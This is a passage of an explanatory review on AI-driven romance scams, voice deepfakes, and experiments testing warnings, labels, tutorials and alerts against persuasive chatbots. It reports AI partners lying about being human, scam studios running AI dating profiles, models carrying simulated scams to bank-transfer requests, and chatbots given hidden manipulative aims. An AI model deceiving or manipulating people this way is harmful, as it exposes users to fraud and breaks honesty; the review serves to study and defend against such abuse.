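Participants had good reason to think either app was safe, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a university study is much less risky than installing one for a stranger, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many people would send money.

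Ten of the 32 people who started dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the two rates to about 31% and 13%. A target who loses interest in a real scammer has escaped, so leaving these people out makes both partners look more successful. The daily minimum had a similar effect, because participants could not let a dull conversation lapse without leaving the study.

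The trust ratings are reasonable evidence that an AI can be better company for a week than a briefly trained staff member. They don't reliably show how large any advantage would be today, because Gressel and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced.

### Doubts that participants explained away

Some participants suspected that their AI partner was not human, usually because it knew so much. Nearly all of them then decided that it was human.

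One woman became suspicious "because of how nice and caring his answers are" and asked whether her partner was using AI to reply. He answered that he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. She came to picture him as a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents. After the researchers told her that her partner was an AI, she wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

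Her suspicion was right and was based on something she had noticed. But she tried to settle it by asking the suspect, and any impostor, human or AI, can lie in reply. A victim of human romance fraud may already have learned this from a scammer's denials.

The AI partner also made mistakes that could have given it away, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice. In a human romance scam, such a slip may mean the scammer has confused two victims. Participants accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", probably because people often forget things. People who expect a computer to have a perfect memory may even take a lapse as evidence that they are talking to a person.

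The AI partner's attention also misled people. Participants sent roughly 70% to 80% of their messages to it. One called it a good listener who "made me feel heard and understood", and another called its company "almost addictive". People learn from friendships that someone who listens for hours probably cares, because most people have little time to give. An AI system can give that much attention to thousands of people at once, so hours of attention are no longer evidence that anyone cares.

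Nobody knows how often participants had similar doubts about the human partner. If they suspected both partners equally, their doubts would show general suspicion rather than discernment.

The study's rules also prevented checks that past victims might have tried. Participants could not call their partners, ask for photographs or tell anyone about the experience until the study was over. Outside the study, a partner who insisted on these conditions would be giving strong warning signs, but here the researchers had set them, so they were not evidence about the partner. Participants had to judge their partners by their texts, and experience with human scammers probably helps least with that.

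### Recognising the AI afterwards

Once participants knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. On their account, participants now saw oddities they had earlier ignored or excused as clear signs of a machine.

Hindsight bias may explain why the signs felt obvious, but it can't explain why 20 people chose correctly. They knew that one partner was an AI but not which one, so they needed some real information to do better than the 11 expected from guessing. Signal detection theory gives a formula for a choice between two options:

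d′ = √2 × z(20/22) ≈ 1.9

This is about twice the d′ of the British adults who judged dating profiles in Whitty's study, though these participants had a week of conversation with their partners. They could tell the partners apart quite well when asked, but during the week most had no reason to wonder whether either was an AI. The test also made the task easy by guaranteeing that exactly one partner was an AI, a guarantee that people on dating sites don't have.

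Hindsight bias is more worrying for its effect on future encounters. A man who learns that his online partner was an AI may remember that she answered at any hour and never lost patience. Both signs now seem obvious, so he concludes that he half knew all along and would catch the next AI sooner. But he is judging the signs after learning the truth. He forgets that they once seemed charming, and he overlooks the honest people who are also patient and reply quickly.

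This is one way a victim could come to believe they know the trick without having learned to spot it. That confidence would be especially misplaced if the next AI partner took a day to reply and sometimes seemed to lose its temper.

People should find it harder to believe they had known all along if they made a written record before learning the truth. Sagarin and colleagues used such a record to show students that an advertisement had fooled them. The participants who texted an AI also made one when they rated their trust in both partners just before the researchers revealed the deception. Showing people their own ratings might prevent this belief, but nobody appears to have tried it.

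To measure hindsight bias, the researchers would have had to ask participants during the week how likely each partner was to be an AI, then ask them afterwards to recall their answers. But asking during the week would have made participants suspicious, which may be why the researchers waited until the end. They also didn't test participants again with another hidden AI, so the study can't show whether the experience made people better at recognizing one or just more confident.

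### Familiar voices

Criminals can also use AI to imitate someone the victim already knows. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about scams that used deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings, images or video of things that never happened. During the scams, the interviewees relied heavily on familiar voices and on whether the situation made social sense, and did little to verify either.

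A lifetime of phone calls taught people to identify callers by voice, which was sensible when few human impostors could imitate a particular relative well. Negative transfer may therefore occur here too, with someone who has only met human fraudsters trusting a cloned voice more than they should.

The interviewees believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well more readily than other impersonations, and checked them less often. One likely reason is that they didn't know a colleague's or distant cousin's voice well enough to notice flaws. They may also have found it awkward to call an acquaintance and ask whether a request was real. The usual advice to call back on a known number works for acquaintances too, but people may be less willing to follow it.

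Most of the seven had seen few harmful deepfakes before and thought of the technology as entertainment. This does not show that more exposure would have protected them, because Zhang and colleagues interviewed only people who had experienced such a scam, and people who recognised a fake at once may have had just as little exposure.

### What AI has changed for scammers

Criminals already use AI heavily in romance scams, mostly alongside human workers. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None of the 145 people reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

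*Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme *Frontline*, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a compound in Myanmar and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. His records show about 50,000 targets in a single month, counting everyone he approached and not only those who paid. He used software built on American AI models. The reporters also drew on leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen scammers, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026).

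The US FTC received over 70,000 reports of romance scams for 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, according to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. These totals cover scams with and without AI, so they don't show how much of the harm AI caused.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That may no longer be true. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimate that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%. They tested 19 models ten times each in a simulated online world. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the model requested a bank transfer in 21 of the 190 runs, at an average cost of about $0.20. All 21 used open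 models. The leading closed models generally stopped earlier, and very small models were not capable enough.

The researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply, so the test measured whether a model could carry out the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. A real relationship lasting months would also cost more than a short simulation. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that automated services related to romance fraud still needed a lot of human review and input.

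Insiders said that scam workers dropped targets who kept expressing doubts, because their time was better spent on someone more trusting. A past victim who asks awkward questions may therefore get rid of a human scammer without ever being sure that he was one. If the cost of an AI conversation does fall to a few cents, sceptical people may lose this protection, because criminals would have much less reason to give up on them.

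### Signs that AI removes and signs that remain

People who have dealt with human romance scammers may have learned to recognize any of the signs below. Some disappear when AI takes over the conversation, while others come from the fraud itself.

| Sign of a scam | What happens when the scammer uses AI |
|---|---|
| Clumsy language | Disappears, even in languages the scammer doesn't speak |
| Long gaps between replies | Disappear if the criminal wants them to |
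| Stolen photographs | Disappear if AI generates new ones |
| Forgotten details | Still occur, but victims may excuse them |
| Refusing a video call | Disappears if the scammer can fake a face or hire a person |
| Refusing to meet in person | Remains |
| Asking for money or an investment | Remains, but may not come from the partner |
| Asking for secrecy | Remains |
| Urgency | Remains for now |

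A video call is no longer enough to show that the person on screen wrote the messages on a dating app. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, mainly for American users. About three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026). More than 4,700 AI characters chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's findings.

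The apps also made money without any character having to ask for it. Users spent credits on matches and chats, and had to buy more when their credits ran out. They would not have thought of the rule never to send money to someone you haven't met, because they were paying the app. A broader rule would be to stop and check whenever continuing a relationship costs money, whoever receives it.

Meeting in person is harder to fake at scale because the criminal has to send someone who matches the photographs to every city where a target lives. A refusal to meet is weak evidence of deception at first, since honest people also have reasons to wait, but months of excuses make it stronger. Agreeing to meet doesn't prove that a partner is honest, as the case of the victims held in Ghana shows.

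Secrecy and urgency help a fraudster whether a human or an AI writes the messages, because both keep the victim from checking. But AI may make urgency less common. Koorimannil had four days to make each victim fall in love, partly because supervisors wanted results from every worker. With an AI partner that costs almost nothing to run, a fraudster could take four months. A past victim who associates scams with pressure might see the slower pace as a good sign.

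Caution alone may not protect people who keep discussing a risk with a deceptive partner who knows how to respond. One victim of a human romance-baiting scam told Gressel and colleagues that she had long refused to invest because she thought it was risky. The scammer praised her caution, apologised for making her uncomfortable and suggested that she help manage his account instead. He then talked about the life they would build together, and she gradually gave in.

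## Warning people before they talk to a persuasive chatbot

The woman in that conversation knew that the investment was risky. She didn't know that the man was using sympathy to get past her caution, and someone could have warned her. Researchers can't easily test such a warning on people who are being defrauded, but in 2026 several teams tested warnings on people talking to chatbots that tried to change their minds. Unlike people with disguised AI partners, these participants mostly knew they were talking to an AI, though they may not have known that someone had told it which conclusion to lead them to.

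In 2025, experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can change political attitudes, sometimes for weeks. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Among those who got no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after two to six exchanges. A typical conversation would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had already found fairly strong effects. The study also had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers expected.

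### Two experiments with a short warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. This is forewarning rather than inoculation because it contains no refutation.

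In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some of them and emotional appeals with others. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about housing and chose whether a $100 donation should go to a non-profit that works against gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 contested issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. Some got only the general warning, and others also learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue for.

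In the first experiment, people who got a warning changed their views by 1.81 points less than people who didn't. In the second, the difference was 3.23 points for the general warning, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and 3.50 points for the warning that named the direction. Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%.

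Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable effect beyond that of the warning itself. This may be because the direction is easy to notice. Someone who says they oppose the death penalty and then hears only arguments for it can tell which side the chatbot is on. But the estimates in the second experiment were uncertain by more than three points either way, so naming the direction could still help or harm a little.

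### What the 48% means

The researchers also report that, on average, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side. Dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of about 24%, half the published percentage.

The figures don't match because each is a separate average. Orchinik and Rand split their data into 32 comparisons, two from the first experiment and 30 from the second. To get the percentage, they divided the warning's effect in each comparison by the change among people who had discussed the same topic, or heard the same kind of appeal, without a warning, and then averaged the results.

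An invented example shows how this can happen. On one topic, people move 4 points without a warning and 2 points with one. On another, they move 12 points without a warning and 6 with one. If the first topic has many more participants, it might get 90% of the weight in the average difference, which is then 2.4 points. If the average change without a warning weights both topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a 30% reduction, although the warning reduced the change by 50% on both topics.

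Something similar probably happened here. The average difference of 2.06 points is close to the result of the larger first experiment. The interval around 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34, which suggests that people without a warning moved much further in one experiment than in the other.

The overall percentage could be too high because the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If the unwarned people on one topic happen to change their views unusually far, the warning looks more effective on that topic. The estimate also looks more precise, so it gets more weight in the average.

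The change from before to after a conversation isn't a clean measure of persuasion either. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone whose usual answer is 70 may mark 85 at first and 70 half an hour later. In these experiments the chatbot argued against whichever side a person started on, so this drop would count as persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect at all. (For people who started between 40 and 60, chance decided the direction.)

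This variation doesn't bias the comparison between warned and unwarned people, because it affects both groups equally, but it does change the percentage. For example, if unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 4, with 2 points in each group due to this variation, the reported reduction is 50%. But the chatbot's influence fell from 6 points to 2, a reduction of two thirds. This problem could therefore make the published figure too low, while another could make it too high. The finding that the warning reduced attitude change is fairly secure, but "by half" is a rough estimate.

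### What the warning left untested

Participants talked to the chatbot soon after the warning and answered the final questions right after the conversation. The effects of similar lessons about misinformation and fraud often fade within days or months, and nobody has tested whether the same is true of this warning. An app could repeat the warning before every conversation, but users might then stop reading it.

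General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 more in the warned groups than in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning's effect is specific to persuasion. The result is reassuring about general trust, but it doesn't show that warned people can tell a persuasive chatbot from a balanced one, because every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade. Researchers would also need to give some warned people a balanced chatbot and see whether they dismiss that too. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this and on whether warnings would weaken conversations that correct false beliefs.

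The topics were political, and most of them have reasonable arguments on both sides. A person who discounts what the chatbot says about them can keep the opinion they already had, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar investment may not have one.

### Knowing that it is an AI

A simpler measure would be to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

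The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Both differences could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a small effect of up to about three points. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the lack of a clear effect. Older participants seemed to respond less to the message when they thought an AI had written it. The word "expert" may have made the label sound like a recommendation.

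Other studies have found that labels make people think less of a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt report in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) that labels lower perceived accuracy but have limited broader effects. A person can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it, so Gallegos and colleagues were right to measure attitudes directly.

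Their participants read a single message, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in a live conversation. They ran the experiment a week before a European Union rule took effect requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. They showed a prominent label on a card before the conversation and kept a banner on the screen throughout. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. The experiment was large enough to rule out any effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction.

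People learned almost nothing new from the label. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. A label could matter more where people mistake an AI for a person, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether or not people thought their partner was human.

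### Knowing what it is trying to do

A third group in the British experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which showed the position it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it was instructed to hide this goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The chatbot had no information about what each participant had seen, so it can't have argued less forcefully with this group.

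This result supports Orchinik and Rand's estimate and avoids one of its problems. The British chatbot argued for the same policy whatever people thought at the start, so random variation in their answers should mostly cancel out.

People who had read the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and said they had argued back more in their heads. They weren't noticeably angrier. This fits the view of Sagarin and colleagues that people resist when they perceive manipulative intent. However, participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who notices that their opinion barely moved may conclude that they had been arguing back.

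So awareness of intent seems to matter much more than awareness of authorship, but "intent" may be too broad a word. Everyone in the British experiment, including people who got no disclosure, read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. They could have guessed that the chatbot was on the campaign's side, and they still moved by 12.6 points. The disclosure also told people about the method and the concealment. Orchinik and Rand didn't mention concealment in their warning, but they did tell people that a model may select its information. Perhaps people resist once they realise that someone chose the facts to persuade them. A campaign's name implies this without making anyone think about it. Neither experiment separated these elements, so this is only a possible reading.

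*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' physical reactions, is less encouraging. After people learned about the tactic, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the shift in their attitudes did not differ from before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the study can't separate its effect from that of tiredness or practice. Still, this is another case of people judging a persuader more harshly without clearly becoming harder to persuade.

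### Playing a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial that tries to show people what chatbots can do, so that they don't have to take a warning on trust. People play a language model as it goes through training. They first predict the next word of a sentence, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable answers earns a higher reward. Along the way they see how a model picks up stereotypes. They also write persuasive messages themselves, so like players of Bad News, they see persuasion from the persuader's side.

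The 274 American participants either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another asked for money without naming a specific cause, and a third helped people book a hotel while favouring certain options. Everyone knew that no real money would change hands.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but this means a smaller drop in the share of people persuaded. If half of untrained people would have agreed, about 37% of trained people would. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and it combines all three agents.

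Trained people were persuaded less often by every agent, including the one that collected for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance. They also see signs of discernment, since among people who agreed to pay, those with training offered more on average to the charity than those without ($72 against $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and those for the agent without a cause probably cover only about 20 people. Of the 34 untrained people who met that agent, 32% agreed to pay anything.

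How the tutorial worked is unclear. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge about AI, but those ratings didn't predict who was persuaded. Unlike the video, the tutorial was interactive and covered persuasion, and either difference could have made people more alert.

### Inoculation by conversation

A chatbot can also be used to teach people to resist misinformation. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built one that seems to believe a misconception, for example about dental hygiene, and leads the user to refute it. This is close to McGuire's original procedure and uses the same 15-point scale of belief. Unlike McGuire's printed passages, a conversation can adapt to what the person already thinks.

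Sixty-one people each talked to the chatbot about one topic, read an essay supporting the true belief on a second, wrote their own refutations on a third, and had no lesson on a fourth. They then read a convincing essay full of misinformation on each topic. These essays lowered their belief in the true claim by 2.18 points with no lesson, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after talking to the chatbot.

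The chatbot's advantage is less certain than these averages suggest. The difference between the chatbot and no lesson was clearly significant when the two were compared directly, but a test across all four conditions was not significant. In a model that accounted for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's benefit shrank to 0.32 points and could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the starting point. From before the lesson to after the attack, belief fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and only 0.54 with the reading, although these differences weren't reliable either.

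Even a firm result would reveal little about persuasive chatbots. The attack was an essay that immediately followed the lesson and used the same four misconceptions that people had just refuted. Other studies in McGuire's series found that inoculation can also protect people against arguments the lesson didn't cover, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Alerts during the conversation

Warnings and lessons only help if people remember them at the right moment. An on-screen alert can remind them, as a banner above a phishing email does. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

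About half of the participants got alerts. After the third reply, they saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure it had used in its latest message. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click the tag to see the wording, an explanation and the hidden aim the tactic might serve.

People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without alerts and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Part of both shifts may be ordinary variation in people's answers, because the researchers offered each person topics on which their first rating had been low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the next time. The chatbot's influence on people who received alerts could therefore be close to zero.

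This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but it came from alerts that no real user could have. The alerts were based on the chatbot's own plan, where it recorded its tactic and aim before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them. This suggests that even specialists often can't tell which tactic a message uses. People who had learned about manipulation from earlier experience would also have only the text to go on.

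The alerts rarely led people to confront the chatbot. People just continued the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. More often, they argued with its claims or asked for other options. Their intention to follow the advice fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a detector whose only input was the conversation. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The chatbot included ten manipulative messages, such as flattery, a slanted comparison of two hotels or a claim to remember the smell of bread. Some participants read a briefing about these tactics beforehand, while others saw a cartoon dog that barked when the detector found one. In a more demanding version of each approach, people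 had to write an example of a manipulative message beforehand or reply to the dog before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

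Only the dismissible alerts differed reliably from no help. In the hotel comparison, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. The briefings may also have worked, since a drop of 12 points is hard to confirm with 30 people per group. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer alerts to briefings.

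As in several of the prebunking and phishing studies, recognizing manipulation and resisting it did not always go together. Four in five participants flagged nothing, and the group that resisted best flagged hardly more than the group without help. But people with alerts may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked. Flattery was particularly hard to notice. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it.

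The detector did better than the one Smith and colleagues tried, probably because the researchers had scripted blatant tactics. In the group with dismissible alerts, it also raised about four false alarms per person among 18 messages meant to be harmless. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't measure whether the alerts also put people off good advice.

### A proposal to learn from being fooled

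All these methods prepare people with information or exercises. In February 2026, Komissarov proposed going further by letting people experience AI failures that have consequences for them, under a teacher's guidance. In the first of three proposed phases, learners are enthusiastic and accept what the AI produces. In the second, they experience a painful failure, which provides the threat that inoculation needs. In the third, they learn to decide case by case whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert.

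The evidence consists of observations from a programming course with 57 students. One student let an AI design a whole application, which then failed in a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure alone, using AI only for smaller parts. Another student got warm praise from an AI for a statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a serious flaw in it. From then on, the student asked the AI what was wrong with a plan before asking whether it was good.

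That second habit is sensible for anyone who uses a chatbot. But the course had no control group, and Komissarov, who taught it, admits to perhaps having noticed mainly the students who fit the theory. The proposal calls for a randomised trial that compares this approach with plain instruction and tests behaviour after a delay. It also says the course does little about emotional attachment to AI, which a romance scammer would exploit.

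Komissarov claims that being fooled teaches what instruction can't. The later experiments count against the strongest version of this claim, because Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced attitude change through instruction alone. The claim may still hold for lasting protection, since a humiliating demonstration is probably easier to remember than a paragraph on a screen, but no trial has compared the two.

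### What a victim of human deception would bring

A man who lost money to a fake investment adviser may have learned to ask what an adviser stands to gain. If he later consults a chatbot about pensions, he may not ask this question, because a chatbot earns no commission. The general warning informs him that people can give a chatbot an aim. He might then resist better than others, because he knows from experience how a friendly adviser selects facts.

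People who have been cheated by others may instead prefer a machine because it seems to have no motives. Participants in Smith and colleagues' study trusted AI slightly more than they trusted other people, but the researchers didn't relate this difference to past experience. Most of the rules that victims learn, such as never paying someone they haven't met, also don't apply to a conversation about politics.

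None of these experiments appears to have measured whether a person had ever deceived the participants. A few measured distantly related experience, knowledge or skills, with discouraging results. Fan and colleagues asked how often people negotiate, sell or promote ideas at work. Each additional point on a seven-point scale was associated with 22% to 26% higher odds of being persuaded by the AI. People who do this work more often may be more used to saying yes during a deal. Knowing the three classic persuasion strategies made no reliable difference, although the researchers tested this knowledge with a single multiple-choice question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who were better at telling real news from fake flagged slightly more manipulative messages but followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. Participants took the news test after the conversation,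 so the experiment could have affected their scores.

Practising persuasion and judging headlines are both different from being defrauded, so these results can't establish how fraud victims would do. Researchers could easily ask participants about past fraud before assigning the warnings. If a quarter of Orchinik and Rand's participants had been defrauded, the sample would have included about 800 victims, enough to see roughly whether the warning works for them. Testing whether it works better or worse for victims than for other people would take a larger sample.
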